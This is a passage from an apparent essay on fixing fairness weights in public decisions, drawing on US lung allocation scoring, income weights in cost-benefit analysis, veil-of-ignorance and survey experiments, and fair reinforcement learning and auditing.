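The American score for allocating donated lungs shows what can happen when an institution fixes weights for thousands of people. In 2024, 3,710 new candidates joined the waiting list and surgeons transplanted lungs from 3,340 deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, used to offer lungs to one category of patients after another. Since March 2023 it has ranked patients by a score out of 100, and it changed the score's weights in May 2026.

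| Factor | Weight in March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Immune sensitisation | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

The committee that set the original weights combined simulations with a public exercise in ranking the factors. OPTN (2021) reports that most participants wanted the two survival measures weighted equally, at about a quarter of the score each. In the simulations, combined survival was also best when each measure had a weight of 25%. The committee adopted the weights of 20% for children and 10% for closeness that the public results supported.

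It did not adopt the weight of about 12% that the public favoured for past living donors in the exercise. These patients very rarely need a lung, and giving them more weight would have meant reducing the weight of something else. For blood type, simulations suggested that a weight of about 5% would do most to even out transplant rates.

### What happened to patients with blood type O

A weight sets only the maximum number of points for a factor. A separate scale decides how many of those points each patient gets. For blood type, the original scale was

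points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1) / 99

where x is the share of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the patient's. The curve is steep, so only a patient who was incompatible with every donor would get all 5 points. Patients with type O are incompatible with half of all donors and got 0.455. Patients with type AB, who can accept lungs from any donor, got 0. A factor with a nominal weight of 5% therefore separated the hardest and easiest blood types to match by less than half a point.

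The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But it worried about favouring type O patients too much, because its simulations predicted that they would receive more transplants under every version of the score. Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that the simulations mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types.

Type O patients can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while everyone else can accept type O lungs too. The old system usually offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, which reserved most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score replaced that priority with less than half a point.

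| | Three months before the score | First three months of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O donor lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list in both periods. They waited longer than before and were more urgently ill than other patients when they received a transplant.

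OPTN corrected the score on September 27, 2023. The weight stayed at 5, but a new scale gave type O patients all 5 points (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023). To build the scale, the committee divided each type's share of incompatible donors by the highest share, so type O scored 1, and then applied a gentler curve.

| Blood type | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|
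| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Type O's lead over type A rose from 0.4 to 4.7 points. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the revision. The median distance lungs travelled also rose, from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

The most careful comparison, *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025), studied adult patients for about six and a half months before and after the revision, adjusting for urgency, height, hospital and other differences. The revision narrowed the gap between type O and type A patients but did not close it. Before the revision, type O patients received transplants at 40% of the rate for type A patients. Afterwards, the type O rate rose by 29%, to 52%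 of the type A rate before the revision.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the revised points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | About 0 | 0 |

Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. A planner who looked only at total deaths would therefore find no regret in the original points, although they shifted transplants and deaths from one group to another. The estimate is exploratory because it assumes that the new points, not the mix of donors, caused the change in transplant rates.

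Other estimates of the harm vary widely. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that OPTN estimated that type O patients lost about 35 transplants in the first three months, while a team at the University of Colorado calculated that the error had probably deprived them of 138.

Correcting one factor also changed the effect of another. Before the revision, a patient 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42, although the points for height had not changed. Lyden and colleagues warn that such side effects may be hard to predict in a composite score.

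The fixed weights were not solely to blame for all this. The committee had looked at simulated outcomes before it decided, so a portfolio of policies from the same faulty simulation would have misled it too. A plan to count transplants by blood type after the launch revealed the mistake. The score as a whole also seems to have saved lives. When it replaced the old system, the death rate among type O patients on the waiting list fell by about 32%, before adjustment for differences between the patients, even though their transplant rate fell by about 15%.

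### More weight on distance

The 2026 change began with a different problem, the skipping of patients on the ranked list by some organisations that recover organs, which offered lungs to others lower down. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that this had become more common since the new score took effect. Long lists of patients at many distant hospitals take hours to work through, so HRSA wanted closeness to count for more.

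On November 17, 2025, the lung committee reviewed simulations of three ways to do this. A version with a weight of 15% cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles (OPTN, 2025). Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Members worried that children and short patients might receive fewer transplants, and noted that compliance had already improved over the previous two months. Twelve members recommended no change until they had more data. When asked which version they would pick if they had to choose, nine picked the 15% version and three abstained.

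Three days later, OPTN's board raised the weight to 15% anyway. OPTN (2026) describes this as an emergency action in response to a directive from HRSA. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the change should shorten journeys and improve compliance but will not completely stop organisations from skipping patients.

All the other weights fell by the same proportion, so the medical factors keep their importance relative to each other, but each now matters less relative to distance. The largest possible difference in distance used to count 40% as much as the largest possible difference in urgency, and it now counts 64% as much.

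OPTN had planned a similar score for kidneys. In early 2025, the kidney committee was still working on how the score could reduce the number of kidneys that go unused or are given to patients out of order, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). OPTN paused the project that July. The project was still on hold in November, when the committee was preparing other proposals for January and February (OPTN, 2025). Kidney patients therefore entered 2026 under the older system, which sorts them into ranked categories.

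### Income weights in public spending

Governments face the same choice when they compare the costs and benefits of a project in money. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a pound the same whoever receives it. Income weights adjust for diminishing returns:

weight = (median income / person's income)^η

The exponent η measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. At η = 0 everyone has a weight of 1, and at η = 1 someone with half another person's income gets twice that person's weight. The formula follows from assuming that well-being rises with income as in α-fairness, with η in place of α. A person's weight is then the value of an extra pound to them divided by its value to someone on the median income.

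The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses η = 1.3. A pound for someone on half the median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. For someone on twice the median, the weight is about 0.4, so a pound counts about six times as much for the poorer person. Under the guide, the weights are optional, and officials who use them should also show the unweighted figures.

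In the United States, a November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use income weights with η = 1.4, which raises the weight at half the median income to about 2.6. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe how a rule affects different groups but are given no income weights. The order revoked the whole revision, including changes to how agencies value future benefits, so it was not a decision about the weights alone.

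The choice of η can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a bus service would cost people on the median income £100 million and bring benefits worth £50 million to people on half the median.

| η | Weight on the benefits | Weighted benefits | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | £50 million | −£50 million |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | £87 million | −£13 million |
| 1 | 2 | £100 million | £0 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | £123 million | +£23 million |
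| 1.4 | 2.64 | £132 million | +£32 million |

If the right value of η is 1.3 and the government uses 0.8, it rejects the service and gives up £23 million in net benefit. If the right value is 0.8 and it uses 1.3, it builds the service and loses £13 million. The difference between the British figure of 1.3 and the American figure of 1.4 does not affect this decision, but it matters more for very poor people. At a tenth of the median income, the weight is about 20 with η = 1.3 and about 25 with η = 1.4.

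Income weights can also count concern for poor people twice. Many appraisals already use one standard value for an hour of travel or a life saved, whatever the person's income, although richer people would usually pay more for either. Applying an income weight on top of the standard value would then give poor people more priority than the formula is meant to.

An η of 1.3 corresponds to a power mean with p = −0.3, under which line 2 would score highest for the metro. But the Treasury's figure describes how well-being depends on income, and well-being may depend differently on service to a metro station.

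### The case for fixing weights

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to fix the weights early and keep them fixed. One is predictability, because patients and doctors plan around a score, including when to join the list and at which hospital. After the board's vote on lungs, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that OPTN had given no date for the change, which made it hard for patients to tell how their scores or waiting times might be affected.

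Fixed weights also treat similar people alike over time. When the weights changed in 2023, a patient with type O blood got 0.455 points for it on September 26, and an identical patient got 5 the next day. Anyone who was passed over that summer could reasonably complain that the same illness later earned a higher score. But if OPTN had kept the original points for consistency, it would have continued to disadvantage patients with type O blood.

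Perhaps the strongest reason to fix weights in advance is that it limits the discretion that a portfolio leaves to officials. It also makes lobbying harder, because a group that wants a higher weight has to argue for it across all future decisions, including those in which it would lose.

Fixing weights in advance offers only as much protection as the rules for changing them. A new government can discard the weights in a day, as Circular A-4 shows. In the lung case, critics objected to the procedure as much as to the new weights. The Lung Transplant Foundation points out that the board acted against the unanimous advice of its medical experts and without the usual prior public comment. HRSA could answer that a ranked list has little effect if organisations ignore it. At the committee's meeting, HRSA's representative said that patients on the list had been skipped for one in five organs the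 year before.

But urgency does not fully explain the lack of consultation. When OPTN revised the blood type points in 2023, patients were losing transplants every week, and OPTN still held a two-week public consultation before the vote. The 2025 change took effect more than five months after the board approved it, which left ample time for a consultation.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the weights between scheduled reviews and publish what evidence would trigger an earlier one. For lungs, the trigger might be a 10% fall in transplants for any blood type over three months. Patients would know what to expect, and a mistake like the one in 2023 would be corrected sooner.

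### Learning the weights from past decisions

A planner can try to infer weights from past decisions instead of choosing them directly. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of officials who closed and reopened schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. If the officials were roughly maximising some welfare function, their choices contain information about which one.

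Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the function is a power mean, and that the researcher knows what each option would have given each person or group. They look for the value of p that best fits the choices. For example, if a council prefers line 2 to both line 1 and line 3, its p is between about −1.2 and 0.83. If it also prefers line 2 to a line that would serve 22% of every group's demand, its p is above about −0.6.

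In general, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, d, if the researcher already knows how much each group counts, and with d log d if the researcher must also learn the groups' weights. Going from 3 groups to 300 multiplies the main term in the formula by less than 4 in the first case and by about 430 in the second.

These growth rates are encouraging, but the guarantees require a lot of data. For example, a researcher might want to be 95% sure that the learned function's error rate on new choices is at most 10 percentage points higher than the best power mean's. With three groups whose weights are known, the published formula requires about 2 million comparisons, which is more decisions than any city council has made. If the weights are unknown, it requires about 20 million.

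The formula covers the worst case, so real problems should need far fewer comparisons. A researcher who can choose the questions does much better, because each well-chosen comparison can halve the range of possible values. Five consistent answers would narrow the council's range from about 2 to about 0.06. Past decisions are less useful because nobody designed them to reveal p, and many may be too one-sided to narrow the range much.

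Inconsistent decisions increase the amount of data required. If each recorded choice has probability ρ of being the opposite of what the welfare function implies, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Compared with ρ = 0, this is about 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1 and about 6 times as many at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.5, the choices carry no information.

Pardeshi and colleagues also developed practical algorithms and tested them on simulated data and on records from an American non-profit that distributes food. The records show how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued the options.

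A more basic difficulty is that past decisions may not reflect what anyone thinks is fair. For example, *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) used the old lung system's ranked lists of patients to estimate how much each factor had counted. Drawing on this work, OPTN reported that about 81% of an adult's priority had depended on closeness to the donor. When OPTN asked the public, the answers supported 10%. A system that had learned its weights from the old lists would have reproduced an emphasis on closeness that came from administrative boundaries and that few people wanted to keep when asked.

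## Whether people agree on how much equality they want

A planner who cannot learn the right weights from past decisions can ask people directly. If most people wanted the same degree of equality, fixing the weights in advance would be less risky. Researchers have studied whether they do through group discussions, games and surveys. People agree fairly well on the kind of rule they want, but much less on the numbers in it.

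### Groups that chose a rule before knowing their income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried to recreate Rawls's veil of ignorance in the laboratory. They ran 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Most groups had to choose a rule for distributing income, and they could add their own ideas to a list of four:

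- the highest possible minimum income (maxmin)
- the highest average income
- the highest average with a guaranteed minimum
- the highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest

In the basic version, the students read about the rules, passed a test on them and tried them out individually for small sums of money. They then discussed which rule to choose, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. A rule won only if all five students supported it. The experimenters drew an income distribution that fitted the winning rule and randomly assigned each student to one of its five income classes. Since the students could end up in any class, they had a reason to care about every class.

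| Rule chosen | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 |
| Maxmin | 1 |

Only seven groups failed to reach the required unanimity, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock. In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry, but many also thought a high minimum would discourage work.

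They agreed less about how high the minimum should be.

| Location | Groups | Average minimum income | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $3,901 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $4,413 |

The Polish groups set the minimum almost twice as high as the others. Even among the Maryland groups, the standard deviation of the minimum was more than a third of the average. If groups setting a floor for the metro varied as much around an average of 12, floors within one standard deviation would range from about 8 to 16. Floors up to 12 select line 2 and higher ones select line 3, so groups that agreed on the principle would still choose different lines.

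### A reply for maxmin

A defender of maxmin can object to how the experimenters described it. The students read that under this rule nobody's income can rise unless the poorest person's income rises too, a restriction that leximin doesn't impose. With a more favorable description, maxmin might have won a few more votes, though hardly enough to close a gap of 63 to 1.

The low stakes are a better objection. Rawls thought maxmin reasonable when the alternatives could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. In these experiments, each $10,000 of yearly income was worth $1, so someone in a class with $12,000 would have received $1.20. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also ran versions with wider gaps between incomes, and versions in which students could lose part of a $40 credit. Only one group chose maxmin across all the versions. But losing part of $40 is far less serious than having poor prospects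 for life.

In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang tested this objection with about 200 students in Taiwan. Each student chose how to divide money between two players without knowing which player they would be. The most unequal option gave one player 240 units and the other nothing. Each step towards equality took 20 units from the first player and gave 10 to the second, until both had 80.

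The students then earned more money by moving sliders to an exact position. They completed about seven more sliders when the screen showed the position as a number. In the control version, everyone saw the numbers, and 14% of students chose the equal split. In another version, only players who had received at least 75 units saw the numbers, and 54% of students chose the equal split.

So a majority chose the maxmin option when falling short meant losing something they needed. But other rules would have selected the same option, because it was the only one that met a floor of 75 and it also produced the greatest total once the sliders were counted. The players gave up 80 units in the first stage and gained about 210 in the second. Teng and colleagues calculate that 22 of the 33 students who chose it were also maximising their own expected utility. They found no special preference for maxmin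 when the threshold was 35, which a less equal division could meet.

The reply therefore weakens the first experiment as a test of Rawls, but it supports a floor at least as well as it supports maxmin. A group's need for a certain level of service is a strong reason to raise the group to that level, but a much weaker reason to raise it further.

Results also depend on which principles participants can choose from. *Decisions behind the veil* describes an experiment that also tested support for Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Participants widely supported both this principle and utilitarianism, but gave priority to utilitarianism.

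### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Measuring the veil's effect requires a comparison group that knows its position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant gathered trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could follow a rule of helping the most disadvantaged players or a rule of gathering as many trees as possible, which meant working in the densest fields. Some participants chose the rule before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

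The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, if half of those who knew their position chose to help, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people | 2.6 |
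| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to keep their choice. After the task, the researchers gave participants a new position and asked which rule they would want in another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of the others.

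Risk aversion seems to explain little of this. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. However, people may mention fairness to justify a choice they made for other reasons.

These results do not contradict the students' preference for a guaranteed minimum, because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer that option. Participants who wanted a minimum had to choose between two rules, either of which they might have rejected in a longer list. The fifth study also suggests that wording matters. Participants saw charts of what each rule would do, but the veil had no clear effect without a phrase such as "most disadvantaged".

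### A rule trained to win votes

Researchers can also let people experience a rule before they judge it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with a four-player investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

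The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

| Rival rule | How it divided the fund | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
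|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |

The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It also beat human referees by 62% to 38%, after they had trained for about an hour to win votes. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule.

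Players evidently cared about who had contributed, and the students in the first experiment also distinguished between the deserving and undeserving poor. Welfare functions such as Nash or maxmin don't reflect these distinctions, because they depend only on what each group receives. A power mean fitted to the votes in this game could therefore leave out much of what the players thought was fair.

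### Surveys on health inequality

Surveys come closest to measuring the parameter a planner needs. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, asked people to choose between two government programmes. Programme A would add 7 years of healthy life for the richest fifth of the population and 3 for the poorest fifth. Programme B would add 3 for the richest and 8 for the poorest. Each of the next six questions reduced programme B's gain for the poorest by one year, down to 2. The question at which someone switched to programme A showed how much total health they would give up for equality.

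Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, repeated the survey in the United States and compared the results with those from England and Japan.

| View | England | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer gains for the rich | 15.6% | 21.1% | 32.7% |
| Give extra weight to gains for the poor | 51.0% | 35.7% | 20.7% |
| Narrow the gap even if the poor also lose | 27.0% | 39.5% | 40.9% |

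In the United States, 1.4% of respondents consistently maximised total health and 4.3% followed maxmin, so few supported the two rules that philosophers have argued about most.

In both England and the United States, the median respondent valued a small gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. But only 35 of the 440 US respondents (8%) were in the category that contained the median, so a planner who adopted the median weight there would be following a view that few people held.

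Many answers are also inconsistent with any welfare function that meets the three requirements for a fair rule. Respondents in the last row of the table violated Pareto efficiency because they were willing to reduce one group's gains without helping the other. Those in the first row violated the transfer principle by preferring programme A even when programme B gave at least as large a total and divided it more equally. Respondents in these two rows made up almost three-quarters of the American sample.

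Some of these answers may be careless. In the American survey, Shimamoto and colleagues excluded more than half of the 965 respondents because their answers were inconsistent. Of those who remained, 65% gave the same answer to all seven questions, which is also the quickest way to finish. They note that another American study, which screened respondents more intensively, found a similar median but no such polarisation. The difference between countries may therefore partly reflect how much attention people paid.

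Even a reliable estimate might not apply to other decisions. The American median corresponds to an Atkinson parameter of 9.1, or p = −8.1. The survey compared groups with 58 and 72 years of healthy life, and at that gap the parameter gives the poorest group about 7 times the weight of the other. Under metro line 1, C has 4% of its demand served and A has 60%. The same parameter would make a small gain for C worth about 50 billion times as much as an equal gain for A, a ratio the respondents surely did not intend.

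### How the question changes the answer

*How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 British studies. The implied weight on gains for the worse-off ranged from 1, which means no extra priority, to infinity. Typical weights were 6 or more when researchers described the groups as rich and poor, while estimates ran from 1 to about 4 when they used neutral labels. The studies also used different methods, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

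People's answers also depend on the kind of choice. In one of the studies, 92% of respondents said that a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 and a rich person with one of 85 should have equal priority for treatment. People may want health policy to favour poorer groups and still object to a doctor asking about a patient's income.

The review also covers a consultation by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the British health service. NICE asked its Citizens Council, a public panel, whether to give priority to disadvantaged people. In the 2006 report, 60% of members wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, while 40% preferred to improve the health of the whole population even if the health gap might widen. But 83% also agreed that resources should go where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population, so the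 results could have been cited in support of either policy.

A participatory system can avoid some of this confusion by making people weigh the aims against each other, as the public ranking exercise for donated lungs did.

### Whether reflection brings agreement

Showing people where they contradict themselves might bring their views closer together. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, tested this with 2,295 British participants. They asked each person whether they supported a particular principle, such as maxmin or the greatest total. The participants then made eight choices between two ways of dividing money among strangers. Some people's choices broke a principle they had accepted. The researchers showed half of these people the conflict and let them change the principle, the choices, both or neither.

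Most people who saw a conflict gave up the principle. The exception was the principle that money should move from richer to poorer people whenever none is lost in the transfer, which most of its supporters kept. This is close to the Pigou–Dalton principle, so the transfer requirement has better support here than in the American health survey. The results also give a planner a reason to show people concrete options, because many endorse a rule in the abstract but reject what it implies.

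Seeing the conflicts also reduced disagreement about some policies, including redistribution. But reflection can also increase disagreement. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* reports an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. Their later choices were less selfish but more polarised, because some valued equality and others efficiency. Removing self-interest leaves this moral disagreement in place and may make it easier to see.

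### What a majority can justify

If people still disagree, the city could hold votes between two lines at a time. Suppose A, B and C have the same number of residents, and everyone votes for the line that serves their own group better. Line 2 beats line 3 with the votes of A and B, line 3 beats line 5 with the votes of A and C, and line 5 beats line 2 with the votes of B and C. Each of the five lines loses to at least one other, so the order in which the city compares them could decide the result.

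The vote for line 5 over line 2 also shows how a majority can impose a large loss on a minority. B gains 22 points and C gains 3, while A falls from 40 to 10. Every welfare function that meets the three requirements ranks line 2 higher. Anyone who dislikes risk would also choose line 2 behind a veil, with an equal chance of belonging to each group. The same residents could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether they knew their group when they voted.

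Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority, and suggest adding protections to what the system maximises. They also trained a second rule on perfectly self-interested simulated players. When the starting amounts were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and people preferred the original rule by 57% to 43%. This offers only limited reassurance, because C's residents, unlike the richer player, cannot make things worse for the others by withdrawing. The metro would serve A and B just as well if C's residents refused to use it.

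Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this method democratic and describe it as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". The criticism seems fair for public decisions, because the players chose between two rules that others had designed, and the result affected nobody outside the game.

Unanimity protects minorities better than a majority vote does. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students reached it, but they did not know which incomes they would get. If A, B and C each had a veto and knew what every line would give them, no line could replace another, because all five are on the Pareto front. The city would build whichever line was the default.

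## What a fairness guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Once a city chooses a fairness rule, it can tell residents what the rule guarantees. The table assumes that the planner knows every policy's return vector exactly.

| Criterion | Guarantee | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | No available policy has a higher total | A group that gets nothing |
| Maxmin | No available policy gives its worst-off group more | Huge losses to other groups for a tiny gain |
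| Generalized Gini or power mean | No available policy scores higher with the chosen weights or p | A different choice after a small change in the weights or p |
| Lorenz front | No available policy Lorenz-dominates any policy in the set | The policy with the greatest total, however unequal |
| Portfolio | For every p up to 1, some policy in it scores at least α times the best | A large loss for one group |

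These guarantees concern numbers, so how far they protect people depends on how the planner arrived at the numbers.

### Fair on average or fair every time

When outcomes depend on chance, the planner can apply the welfare function either to the average returns or to each run. If G is the list of returns from one run and W is the welfare function, the two scores are:

- welfare of expected returns: W(E[G])
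- expected welfare: E[W(G)]

A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives each group 1.5 on average but always leaves one with nothing. If W is the minimum, the coin toss beats a policy that always gives (1.4, 1.4) on the welfare of expected returns (1.5 against 1.4) but loses on expected welfare (0 against 1.4). Fan and colleagues use a similar example to defend expected welfare, because a policy can be fair by the welfare of expected returns and still be unfair in every run. For the minimum, Nash welfare and the Gini formula, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. A guaranteed level of expected welfare therefore also holds for the welfare of expected returns, but the reverse is not true.

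*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite view, that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. This is too strong, but expected welfare can favour a policy that gives the worse-off group less over many runs. For example, suppose one policy always gives two groups (4, 2), while another tosses a coin between (6, 1) and (1, 6). The average minimum is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so expected welfare favours the first. After 100 runs, however, the first policy has given the groups 400 and 200, while the coin toss has given them about 350 each.

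Kim and colleagues therefore recommend expected welfare for one-off decisions and the welfare of expected returns for repeated ones. But returns take many repetitions to even out. With the coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3), the worse-off group has on average about 75% of an equal share after 10 tosses and 92% after 100.

It also requires the same people to be present each time. A city builds a metro line once, and a kidney patient who loses a lottery gains nothing from another patient's transplant. Such a lottery equalises chances but not outcomes, though that may be the best that anyone can do.

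A guarantee can also depend on where the system starts. In Cousins and colleagues' example, a system repeatedly gives 1 unit to one of two groups. They extend it by letting one group begin with a lead. If the lead is 3 and γ is 0.9, the fair policy gives the unit to the leading group only a third of the time, and both groups end with 6. Choosing by coin toss would leave the leading group with 7.5 and the other with 4.5.

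### Changing the units

Bertsimas and colleagues divided each group's return by its best possible return when they measured the price of fairness. The table gives this ratio for all five metro lines.

| Metro line | A, % of best | B, % of best | C, % of best | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 161 |
| Line 2 | 67 | 56 | 63 | 186 |
| Line 3 | 40 | 40 | 95 | 175 |
| Line 4 | 32 | 38 | 100 | 170 |
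| Line 5 | 17 | 100 | 79 | 196 |

Equal weights now select line 5 instead of line 1, and maxmin selects line 2 instead of line 4. Nash welfare still selects line 2. The Lorenz front previously contained lines 1 to 4, but now contains only lines 2 and 5 because line 2 dominates the others.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, consider one model that makes predictions for several groups. They argue for measuring each group's improvement over a simple baseline as a share of the greatest improvement possible for that group, and maximising the lowest share. In one test, a model predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, which was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. A rule that minimised the largest absolute shortfall from a group's best achieved 82% of the possible improvement for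 non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were worse than if the model had ignored age. The share-based rule achieved 57% for both groups.

Such differences are common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, and the possible improvement was similar for both groups in only 27% of them.

But dividing by each group's best makes the result depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose engineers propose the sixth line from the earlier example, which serves 59% of C's demand but only 3% of A's. C's best rises from 19% to 59%, so line 2 now gives C 20% of its best instead of 63%. Maxmin then selects line 4 instead of line 2. An engineer who wanted line 4 could therefore get it by proposing a line that the city would never build. Nash welfare resists this too, because it compares the lines without using each group's best.

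### Who counts as a group

The criteria in the first table ignore group size. The Lorenz test therefore discards line 5 even in the earlier population example, where C has half of the residents and line 5 has the highest average per person. If the planner instead applies the test to residents, giving each resident their group's figure, line 5 stays and line 1 drops out. Line 2 beats line 1 at every step, because the worst-served half of the city gets 12 instead of 4 and the average is also higher.

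A group's figure can also hide inequality among its members. Line 4 serves 19% of every group's demand, but it might serve 38% of the demand from the half of C's residents who live near a station and none from the rest. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, point out that group measures cannot detect unfairness between individuals. They suggest combining them with a rule that similar people should have similar chances of each decision. Someone then has to define "similar", which may be as contentious as choosing the weights.

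People also belong to several groups at once. Cimpean and colleagues write that fair treatment of all the groups a person belongs to ensures fair treatment of the person as a member of them. That doesn't follow if the person belongs to a neglected combination of groups. Suppose a line serves these percentages of demand, and the four combinations contain equal numbers of people:

| | Lower income | Higher income |
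|---|---|---|
| Older residents | 0 | 20 |
| Younger residents | 20 | 0 |

Older and younger residents both average 10, as do people on lower and higher incomes. Older people on lower incomes still get nothing.

The planner can treat every combination of characteristics as a group, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) develops algorithms for large numbers of overlapping groups. The algorithms' guarantee applies to a mixture of policies. A planner who wants to use one of these policies alone has to test it separately, and the test shows only how likely that policy is to satisfy every group's constraint.

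### Errors in measurement and learning

More groups mean fewer records for each. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the number of records an auditor needs per group to measure its rate of favourable decisions directly grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many records. By a standard calculation, a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 400 records per group, and a margin of 1 point requires about 10,000. For 1,024 groups, the 5-point margin requires about 400,000 records in total.

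Real audits often have few records for some groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines whether audit results change when the same model runs with different numerical settings. One of its comparisons measured how well a model identified diabetes patients who would return to hospital, using 43 records for one racial group and 31 for another. If the model's true identification rate were 50% in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 23 percentage points about one time in 20.

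Changing the settings altered 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had left uncertain, and none of the other 43.

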